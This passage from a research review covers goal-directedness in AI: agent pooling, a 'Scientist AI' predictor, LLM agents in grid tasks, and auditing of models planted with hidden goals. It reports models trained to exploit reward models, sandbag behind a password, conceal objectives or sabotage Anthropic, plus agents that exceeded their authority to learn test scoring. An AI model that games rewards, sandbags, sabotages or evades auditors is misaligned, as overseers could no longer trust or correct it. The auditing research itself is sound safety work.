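where the weights β_i add up to one and Z makes the probabilities do the same. Networks usually end by adding up scores and converting them into probabilities, and adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities in this way. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

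Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i] > 0.

Ann gives going left a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.2. Pooling their beliefs with equal weights gives 0.6, which lowers Ann's expected utility from −0.33 to −0.98 and Bob's from −0.50 to −1.05. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, two agents with different beliefs can never both benefit from pooling, because the pooled probability always lies between the two original ones. If both agents favour the same outcome, the one who favours it more strongly loses expected utility, and if they favour different outcomes, both do.

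With three outcomes, both agents can gain from pooling. For example, two agents might each give a café a probability of 0.90, while one gives a park 0.08 and a library 0.02, and the other gives the park 0.02 and the library 0.08. Their pool gives the café 0.918 and the park and library 0.041 each. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360 because the pool moves probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favour.

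Ordinary averaging, called linear pooling, never allows this, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues compare it to picking a dictator at random, where each agent's weight is its chance of being picked. A predictor pools linearly when it is unsure whether Ann or Bob is walking, which is why its first prediction was 0.55 and not 0.6. Uncertainty about who is acting therefore does not make the candidates a coalition in this theory's sense.

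The theorems also limit what we can learn about a network by decomposing it into agents. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different components, so finding such components in a network's output is not evidence that the network contains separate agents. An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

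#### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out the opposite character. They call the helpful component Luigi and a component that counteracts it Waluigi. If training gives Luigi more weight but the model's overall behaviour must stay nearly the same, something has to cancel Luigi's extra influence, and they argue that this will be Waluigi.

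For example, suppose Luigi's weight rises by 0.1 and the weight of a component that favours no outcome falls by 0.2. If Waluigi is Luigi's exact opposite, giving Waluigi the remaining 0.1 leaves the overall behaviour unchanged to a first approximation. But if the model also contains Mario, a second component identical to Luigi, moving 0.1 from Mario to Luigi also leaves the behaviour unchanged, without changing Waluigi's weight.

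The general theorem allows for this with a term for friendly components that lose weight. The conditions of the simplest version, in which Waluigi's weight "must increase", can't all hold together. It assumes that Waluigi is the only opponent and that no other component loses weight. Since the weights must add up to one, Luigi's gain could then come only from Waluigi, whose weight would have to fall. For both weights to increase, a neutral or weakly friendly component must lose weight, as in the example.

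According to a further theorem, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone, for the same small change to the model. The result relies on an approximation for small changes and has not been shown to hold for a training method in practice. Lee and colleagues caution that the personas are names for parts of a probability model and may not correspond to anything identifiable in a real network.

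The most important assumption is in the definition of an agent, which sets its utility to log P_i. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that networks are trained to maximise log-probability. But training adjusts predictions to fit fixed data, while the welfare calculation rates outcomes by how well they fit fixed predictions. By that measure, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 would be better off if it always rained. This makes sense if the distribution describes what an agent tries to bring about, a view Lee and colleagues adopt from active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their predictions come true. Applying that view to a network that only predicts assumes, without showing it, that the network has preferences about outcomes. The theorems describe how such preferences combine, but they aren't evidence that a predictor has them.

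### Can a pure predictor stay free of goals?

The argument for goal-free prediction is that the Ann and Bob network learns from a record its outputs can't change, so training never rewards it for influencing anyone. It can therefore represent Ann's goal without having a preference about where she goes.

Bengio and Ghosn, with their co-authors, try to use this to argue for the safety of a system they call the Scientist AI Predictor. They do not make the same claim for current language models, which they suspect acquire implicit agency through training. Their predictor would be trained from scratch rather than from a language model's weights.

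The predictor's training data would distinguish facts from claims. A web page asserting that the Earth is flat would enter the data as "this page stated that the Earth is flat". The shape of the Earth would be a separate, hidden variable that helps explain why people write what they do. The predictor would then estimate how likely a statement is to be true, instead of continuing a text as its author would. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed set of data.

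The other main requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, which may score the predictor on how well it forecasts the results of an action, but never on whether its published forecasts led to good results. If the results of those forecasts become known, they can enter a later predictor's training data only as ordinary observations. Separate code that people can inspect should choose any actions and include a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor expects its release to raise the risk of harm too much.

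#### The bound and its assumptions

Even with an honest target, training might pass through or end at a dangerous predictor. Bengio and Ghosn compare predictors that fit the target about equally well. They prove that at any point in training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of fit before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if C is assumed to be finite, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Neither can be computed directly in practice.

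They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

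However, a neural network's errors are unlikely to be even roughly independent. One learned rule, such as "underestimate this kind of harm", could produce all 10,000 errors at once. A hidden optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe would also coordinate errors. Bengio and Ghosn reply that this pattern of errors, whatever produced it, would still be rare among predictors that fit equally well. They concede that it might not be rare if changes to the network that hardly affect its fit tend to produce harmful errors. A search for dangerous predictors could refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

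For C, they argue that training has no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible for harm itself, but training can favour a mechanism because it predicts well, and such a mechanism might also pursue goals. Leela's network learned to look ahead because doing so helped it match its training targets. A predictor might similarly learn to plan because planning helps it forecast people who plan, though using those plans to pursue a goal of its own would be a further step.

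#### Forecasts that change the outcome

Accuracy also does not always determine which forecast a predictor should give. Suppose a forecast of a bank run makes customers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 95% might both prove correct if people believed them. Bengio and Ghosn treat the published forecast as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues treat a model's own actions, so the predictor can calculate what each forecast would cause. The inspectable code then chooses between the forecasts by stated criteria, so people can see who or what made the choice, although it still affects the world.

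Their formal version of consequence-invariance also has a gap, which they point out. In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecasts influence its direction. Under the requirement, a predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so it can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, but it could still steer the number towards zero because zero is its own mirror image.

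#### Hidden knowledge and added agency

Another objection is that a network might contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and Ghosn's design requires the predictor to explain its answers in written statements and estimate their probabilities, so an explanation that doesn't support the answer lowers its accuracy. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some of a network's internal representations may have no equivalent in words. They also set aside misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes, and interactions between several predictors. They list requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but do not yet have a working method for it.

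Critics might also say that a system has to act to be useful, for example by running experiments or searching for information. Bengio and Ghosn would let the surrounding code do this, but they warn that training the predictor on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude. Their guarantees also do not cover agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments suggest that building such an agent could be fairly easy when the predictor has learned from goal-directed behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train a small policy that chose the predictor's internal codes, without changing the predictor's weights. This was enough to make the predictor complete tasks it had almost never completed by chance.

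## Language model agents: behaviour and activations together

An agent built from a language model gets a goal in words, then repeatedly writes an action and receives the result. If it fails, it may have lacked the ability to reach the goal or may not have fully pursued it.

### Ability and effort

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates the two by testing a model on each part of a task and using the results to predict how well it could do the whole task. The score is

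GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_πc*] − E[R_π₀]),

where R_π is the model's result, R_π₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R_πc* is the best result that any policy with the model's capabilities c could expect.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm, and a random pair averages 16 cm. If the model should average 17.6 cm given its measuring skill, but actually averages 17.2 cm, its score is (17.2 − 16)/(17.6 − 16), or 0.75.

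The blocks in the experiments were 5 to 10 cm high, and each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The models could take any number of readings. A model that ranked the blocks by one reading of each would rank a 9 cm block as taller than a 10 cm block about 23% of the time. Averaging four readings of each would lower this to about 7%.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
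|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers move by move | The same, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

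For the first task, the researchers recorded the errors a model made when its only job was to estimate a height. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding such errors to the real heights and building the tower that was best according to the resulting estimates. The average result across the simulations was the result they expected from the model at full effort. In the two building tasks, they also replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction.

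They tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, although both seemed to fall slightly short when gathering information. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their scores were lower. The models ranked roughly the same on all four tasks.

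Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but it used a single reading of each block and built a suboptimal tower. Long conversations can make a model perform worse, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one conversation. The models generally still did better than on the whole task. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved when told to "really go for it", but remained far below its predicted result.

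This is good evidence that the models had abilities they did not use. But the method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks, and one that doesn't will get too high a score. A low score could also mean the model was strongly pursuing something else. The researchers point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The score measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so it can't detect a goal the model learned in training.

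### Moves in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with probes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, with letters marking its position and the goal. It reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The grids had 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops.

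The share of optimal moves (those on a shortest path) fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The researchers showed the model the whole grid because hiding part of it made the model's failures hard to interpret. When some squares were hidden, both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1 Thinking retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends.

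To test whether the model relied on familiar layouts or favoured certain directions, the researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to its performance in 300 pairs of grids. The model therefore seems to respond to where the goal is, but it need not plan a route. A rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" would pass this test too, and it would also do worse as the number of walls increased.

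The next test added a key and a locked door that blocked the route. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. About 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. In another grid, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

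The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. The prompt may also have contributed by explaining how keys open doors and stressing that the key had to come first. Either way, the stated goal does not fully predict the model's moves. More than one target influenced them, as with the maze network that went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

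### Maps and plans in the activations

The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and again just after it finished. They trained probes to predict what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. In 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares and a non-linear one for 75.7%.

The non-linear probe produced blurred maps. Depending on the size of the grid, it correctly labelled the goal square 83–99% of the time and the model's own square 72–100% of the time, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same labels. It also missed many walls. Its best guess for either position was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids. A non-linear probe can compute part of the map itself, so it is unclear how much of each map the network had already computed.

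An imprecise map could explain some of the model's mistakes. If the network represents the goal one column too far to the left, a wrong move in the real grid may be optimal on the map decoded from the network. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

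But in open areas, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even an inaccurate map will make many wrong moves look right. In the densest mazes, where there are fewer good moves, the figure was 37.4%. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well than the real grids did, since 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the maps and about 87% in the grids. The maps did better than the grids when several candidate positions were allowed for the model and the goal, but extra candidates also make more moves count as optimal.

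A second decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted them all at once, so it couldn't use one predicted move to guess the next. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The activations from before reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together. With them, the decoder got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder that detected only the general direction would easily beat it.

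The maps also became harder to read during reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. The researchers think reasoning shifts the network's activations from the overall layout towards the next move. This would suit the task, because the model has to output only one move before it receives an updated grid.

To test whether the model uses this information, they copied activations from runs in which the model or the goal was in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers changed it every time when done at the positions that describe the grid or those just before the answer, but not elsewhere. Replacing every layer at those positions is almost the same as supplying a different grid or a different answer. The Sokoban researchers could change a network's route by editing its plan, but nobody has yet done this with the maps and plans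 in GPT-OSS-20B.

### From represented state to chosen move

An agent might make a bad move because it misjudges the situation, prefers the wrong outcome, or fails to act on what it represents. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They analysed 3,194 decisions by the same model in one 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door.

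Probes gave a belief distribution q over the possible states. To estimate a value g for each state, the researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to the model's own moves. If T(s, a) is the state that follows from action a in state s, the belief-action gap is

R = max_a′ E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))].

Suppose the belief gives a 70% chance that the agent is on square A, where going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and a 30% chance that it is on square B, where these values are reversed. Going right then has an expected value of 0.7 and going up 0.3, so an agent that goes up has a gap of 0.4. Knowing its position would raise the best expected value from 0.7 to 1, but the researchers count this loss from uncertainty separately.

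The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, but the probes became less accurate. For states they had not seen in training, they identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, compared with 2.6% by chance. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

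This conclusion is less secure because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, with four moves to choose from. A large gap may therefore mean that the researchers misidentified the model's preferences, not that the model failed to act on its beliefs. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so a better fit could account for some of the fall.

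A control experiment in a grid with four rooms gives clearer evidence that the model doesn't use everything it represents. When the researchers kept the same activations but fitted the values to optimal moves instead of the model's own, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore predict the optimal move far more reliably than they predict the model's choice. In three other cases, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly said the way was blocked. Asking may have brought out information that the model didn't use when it chose the move.

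#### When the model decides

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move, to track how its decision formed. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through. When the model clearly stated a choice in the text, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

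These changes of preference rarely came from correcting a mistake about the grid. At each point, the researchers asked the model six questions about its current situation, including whether there was a wall in each direction. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with any answer changing between correct and incorrect.

The written reasoning nevertheless had a strong influence. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave the move that went with the reasoning a probability of 0.60–0.67, compared with 0.13–0.17 for its original move. Inserting a sentence that said the model's second choice was correct changed its preferred move in every case where the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. By contrast, adding a vector associated with a chosen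 move to the activations produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random vector did.

The model's choice of move therefore seems to depend partly on the text. The model often accepted an inserted claim, perhaps because it treats its own earlier output as evidence, as in the self-delusion of bandit players. A system that pursued the goal reliably would presumably have checked the claim against the grid, which was still in its prompt. Someone who examined only the activations at one moment could miss much of what determines the agent's choice.

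### Planning words ahead

Rhyme is a simpler test of planning in text, because a writer often has to prepare for the last word of a line before reaching it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the researchers found parts of the activations that they identified with the word "rabbit". When they suppressed these, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which also changed the words before the rhyme. They also made the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.

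In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. They subtracted the average activations for lines with one rhyme from those for lines with another, as Karvonen did for chess skill. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations at a single position near the end of the first line.

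In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and the model continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the edit, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The edited models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without the edit.

The words leading up to the new rhyme are better evidence of planning than the rhyme itself. The edit may only change the sound that the network associates with the first line, and the network could retrieve that sound when it reaches the end of the second. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the models fill in the missing word. All of the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Shared subject matter could contribute, since a line about wings may lead to one about singing, but the edits changed the middle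 words while the first line stayed the same.

Intervening at the end of a question to change the planned noun also affected whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun in its answer.

These experiments are evidence of internal planning, in the sense that a network represents a later word and uses it to choose earlier ones. But the planned outcome is part of the network's own text, and a network trained to predict poems could learn to do this simply because poets prepare for their rhymes.

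### Stated preferences

Another approach is to ask language models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function to the choices. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that the model chooses x over y with probability

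P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average utility each have a probability of 0.5.

The fitted utility function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Such cycles occurred in less than 1% of triples in the largest models, compared with 25% if choices were random. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

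One objection is that the answers depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge such framing effects, so they present each pair of outcomes in both orders and pool the answers. If a model chooses x 90% of the time when x comes first and 30% when it comes second, the pooled figure of 60% looks like a mild preference for x, even though the order affected the answers more than the outcomes did. Pooling removes a simple bias towards the first option, but the fitted utilities then describe an average over framings and may not match the answers under any one of them.

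In a more serious case from their own results, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. They treat the pairwise choices as evidence of its underlying values, but the choices and any denial are both answers to questions, and it isn't obvious why the choices should count more.

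A goal should also affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven newer models had coherent preferences, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of new choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. A sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low if its entry won. A panel of language models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

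| First version of the prompt | Second version | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No promised outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A lack of room to improve can't explain it, because an appeal for effort improved the models' work. However, the models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay. Writing quality is also only one way a preference might show. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

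The harmful outcomes are an exception, because promising them did affect the work. This resembles the response to changed consequences that Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the wording may trigger poor writing without the model weighing the outcome. Coherent answers show that a model has a fairly stable ranking of outcomes, but there is little evidence so far that it uses the ranking as a goal.

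### Unauthorised actions

In 2026, developers reported several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of them and inferred in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored. This is evidence of purposeful behaviour, but the purpose may have come from the assigned task, from habits that training had rewarded, or from messages the agents sent one another. Their written reasoning isn't enough to identify the source, because a model's preference may form well before it appears in the text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls. Investigators would learn more by repeating an incident in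 a safe simulation with a different scoring rule and checking whether the agents' behaviour changed to match.

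## Language models trained to have a hidden goal

Nobody can check a report that an ordinary language model has a hidden goal, or that it has none, because nobody knows which goals the model has, if any. Researchers therefore train a goal or behaviour into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. They call the altered model a "model organism" and the exercise an "auditing game". Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often a method finds it and how often the method gives a false positive on a model with nothing planted in it.

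### A model that flatters its graders

Companies often train chat models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make systematic errors, such as giving higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the objective of producing whatever reward models score highly, even when the high score is an error. They first taught it about a range of these errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. To check whether it had learned the general objective, they tested it on errors it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, and it exploited those too. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

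Four teams investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had trained into it, and three found it. Sparse autoencoders helped by showing the teams which recognisable features were active while the model answered. The paper also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to activations, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The objective may still appear in that message even if the model has learned to conceal it when writing as the assistant.

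Four teams are too few to show which technique mattered, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading activations and searching the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one, and an outside auditor would often have no training data to search.

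### Detection rates across 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using four training recipes for each. Half of the resulting 56 models learned from sample conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then gave every model either a weaker or a stronger form of training against confessing. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

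| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | Has the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automatic prompts | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | Fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three, without automatic prompts | The investigator writes its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
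| Honesty steering | Adds a vector for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's behaviour. Five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing. On models trained on conversations, these tools made little difference, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points where the training against confessing was stronger.

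The activations sometimes contained relevant information that the investigator didn't use. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed the behaviour. Tools that read activations worked better when the topic of the hidden behaviour was a strong hint. For models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, in one of the four recipes, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With prefilling using automatic prompts, which needs no access to activations, the investigator found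 it in 15 runs.

The comparison therefore measures the tool and the investigator together, and a more capable investigator might learn more from the activations. The scoring is also generous because it doesn't penalize the investigator's other nine guesses, even though a real auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would not be much use.

### False alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models trained to sandbag, which means performing below one's ability on a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained two models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password. It trained three others to perform normally but gave them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging,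 using transcripts, prompts and probes. It identified one of the two, missed the other, and wrongly classified all three normal models as sandbagging.

A deception probe flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues consider probes much more effective here than transcripts and prompts. But the planted habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team had no good way to tell which readings to trust. In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example brought both sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. Two of the team's five final classifications were correct, slightly fewer than random guessing would average.

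An audit at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and kept two benign versions for comparison. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these were easy to miss among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

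The second game favoured its auditor because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing or designed the benign models to mislead. Together, the two games suggest that auditors can find open misconduct but easily mistake innocent oddities for concealment.

An auditor's detection rate can depend heavily on how many false positives are accepted. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested agents that look for harmful fine-tuning and can both inspect the training data and question the model. A single agent detected 5.6% of the harmful cases when no false positives were allowed, and 40.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Pooling several audits raised these figures to 49.4% and 55.8%, respectively.

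Suppose the single agent's rates held for hidden goals, and 10 in 1,000 models had one. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the agent would correctly flag about 4 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten of the models it flagged would have no hidden goal. Auditing games usually plant something in a large share of the models, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be if hidden goals were rare.

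### A goal, a habit or a description

A successful audit may have found a goal, which leads the model to select actions for their outcomes. It may instead have found a habit, which produces the same actions as the goal would in familiar situations, whatever their outcomes. Or it may have found only that the model can repeat a description of itself, which it may not act on.

Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are easiest to understand as habits. A model doesn't need a goal to flatter every user or grow more cheerful as a conversation goes on. A few descriptions do mention a goal, such as secretly wanting users to become emotionally attached, but an investigator succeeds by naming the behaviour, whether or not the model pursues an outcome. Likewise, Taylor and colleagues describe their password-locked models as only a simple stand-in for a model that underperforms strategically to achieve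 something else.

An experimenter can test whether a model has a goal or a habit by changing which action serves the goal, as in Kenton and colleagues' tests of adaptation. The saboteurs at Anthropic were trained on transcripts that included deleting files. Suppose one of them finds a file that an intruder planted to damage the company. A model with the goal of harming Anthropic should leave the file alone, while one with a habit of deleting files during Anthropic's work would delete it. Treutlein and colleagues found that two of the saboteurs also sabotaged question-answering tasks, although their training examples of sabotage all came from coding. This rules out a habit limited to code, but a general habit of giving bad answers about Anthropic would produce the same result.

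There is stronger evidence of a goal in the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained, because it exploited reward-model errors that it had learned about but had not been trained to exploit. The evidence would be stronger still if the model stopped exploiting an error after reading that reward models no longer made it.

A different control is needed to tell whether a tool has detected a model's goal or only a description the model has learned. AuditBench's invented documents describe tests of a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and the prompt then tells the model that it is PRISM-4. Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on these documents, and its advantage was much smaller on models trained on conversations. We would expect this if the tool often got the model to reproduce its documents. An experimenter could train a second model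 on the same documents but give it another name and no reason to behave like PRISM-4. If a tool reported the behaviour equally often for both models, it would be detecting the description rather than the goal.

A model trained only on conversations may still contain a description of its hidden goal. Researchers trained one of the saboteurs only on examples of sabotage, after removing the instructions that had produced them. When they had it continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities.

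Other researchers try to get such descriptions on purpose. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a small set of extra weights, trained across many models with known behaviours so that adding them to a new model makes it describe what it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that this method missed some of their seven planted behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own version, which also uses the model's training data, detected all seven and made about half as many false reports. A correct self-report is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour serves a goal.

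Some auditing research concerns hidden knowledge rather than hidden goals. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) conceal a fact, such as the user's gender, while using it. The researchers looked for the fact in the activations, reasonably assuming that a model has to represent a secret in order to use it. A goal may be harder to find, because it may consist in how a model chooses among outcomes rather than in any one thing the model represents. It may also belong to a persona such as PRISM-4 rather than to the network that produces the persona.

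### From planted goals to unplanned ones

Planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave a trace in the activations that is obvious even on unrelated text. A goal that arose during ordinary training might not leave such a trace, because it would have developed alongside everything else the model learned.

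In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a hidden behavior matters. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, whichever method had produced it. Activation oracles still revealed the quirk much more often in some models than in others. Models whose quirk came from data mixed into an ordinary stage of training, which is probably the most realistic method, were often among the hardest to interpret.

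The researchers also passed these quirks to new models by training them only on the original models' answers. The oracles' average accuracy fell from 41.1% on the original models to 16.3% on the new ones. The best results generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of the model it was made from. Many deployed models can't be compared this way, because no version of them exists that differs only in lacking the unwanted goal.

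This is strong evidence that a success rate on one kind of model with a planted quirk doesn't carry over to another kind, let alone to models with unplanned goals. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the models tested had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were simple habits.

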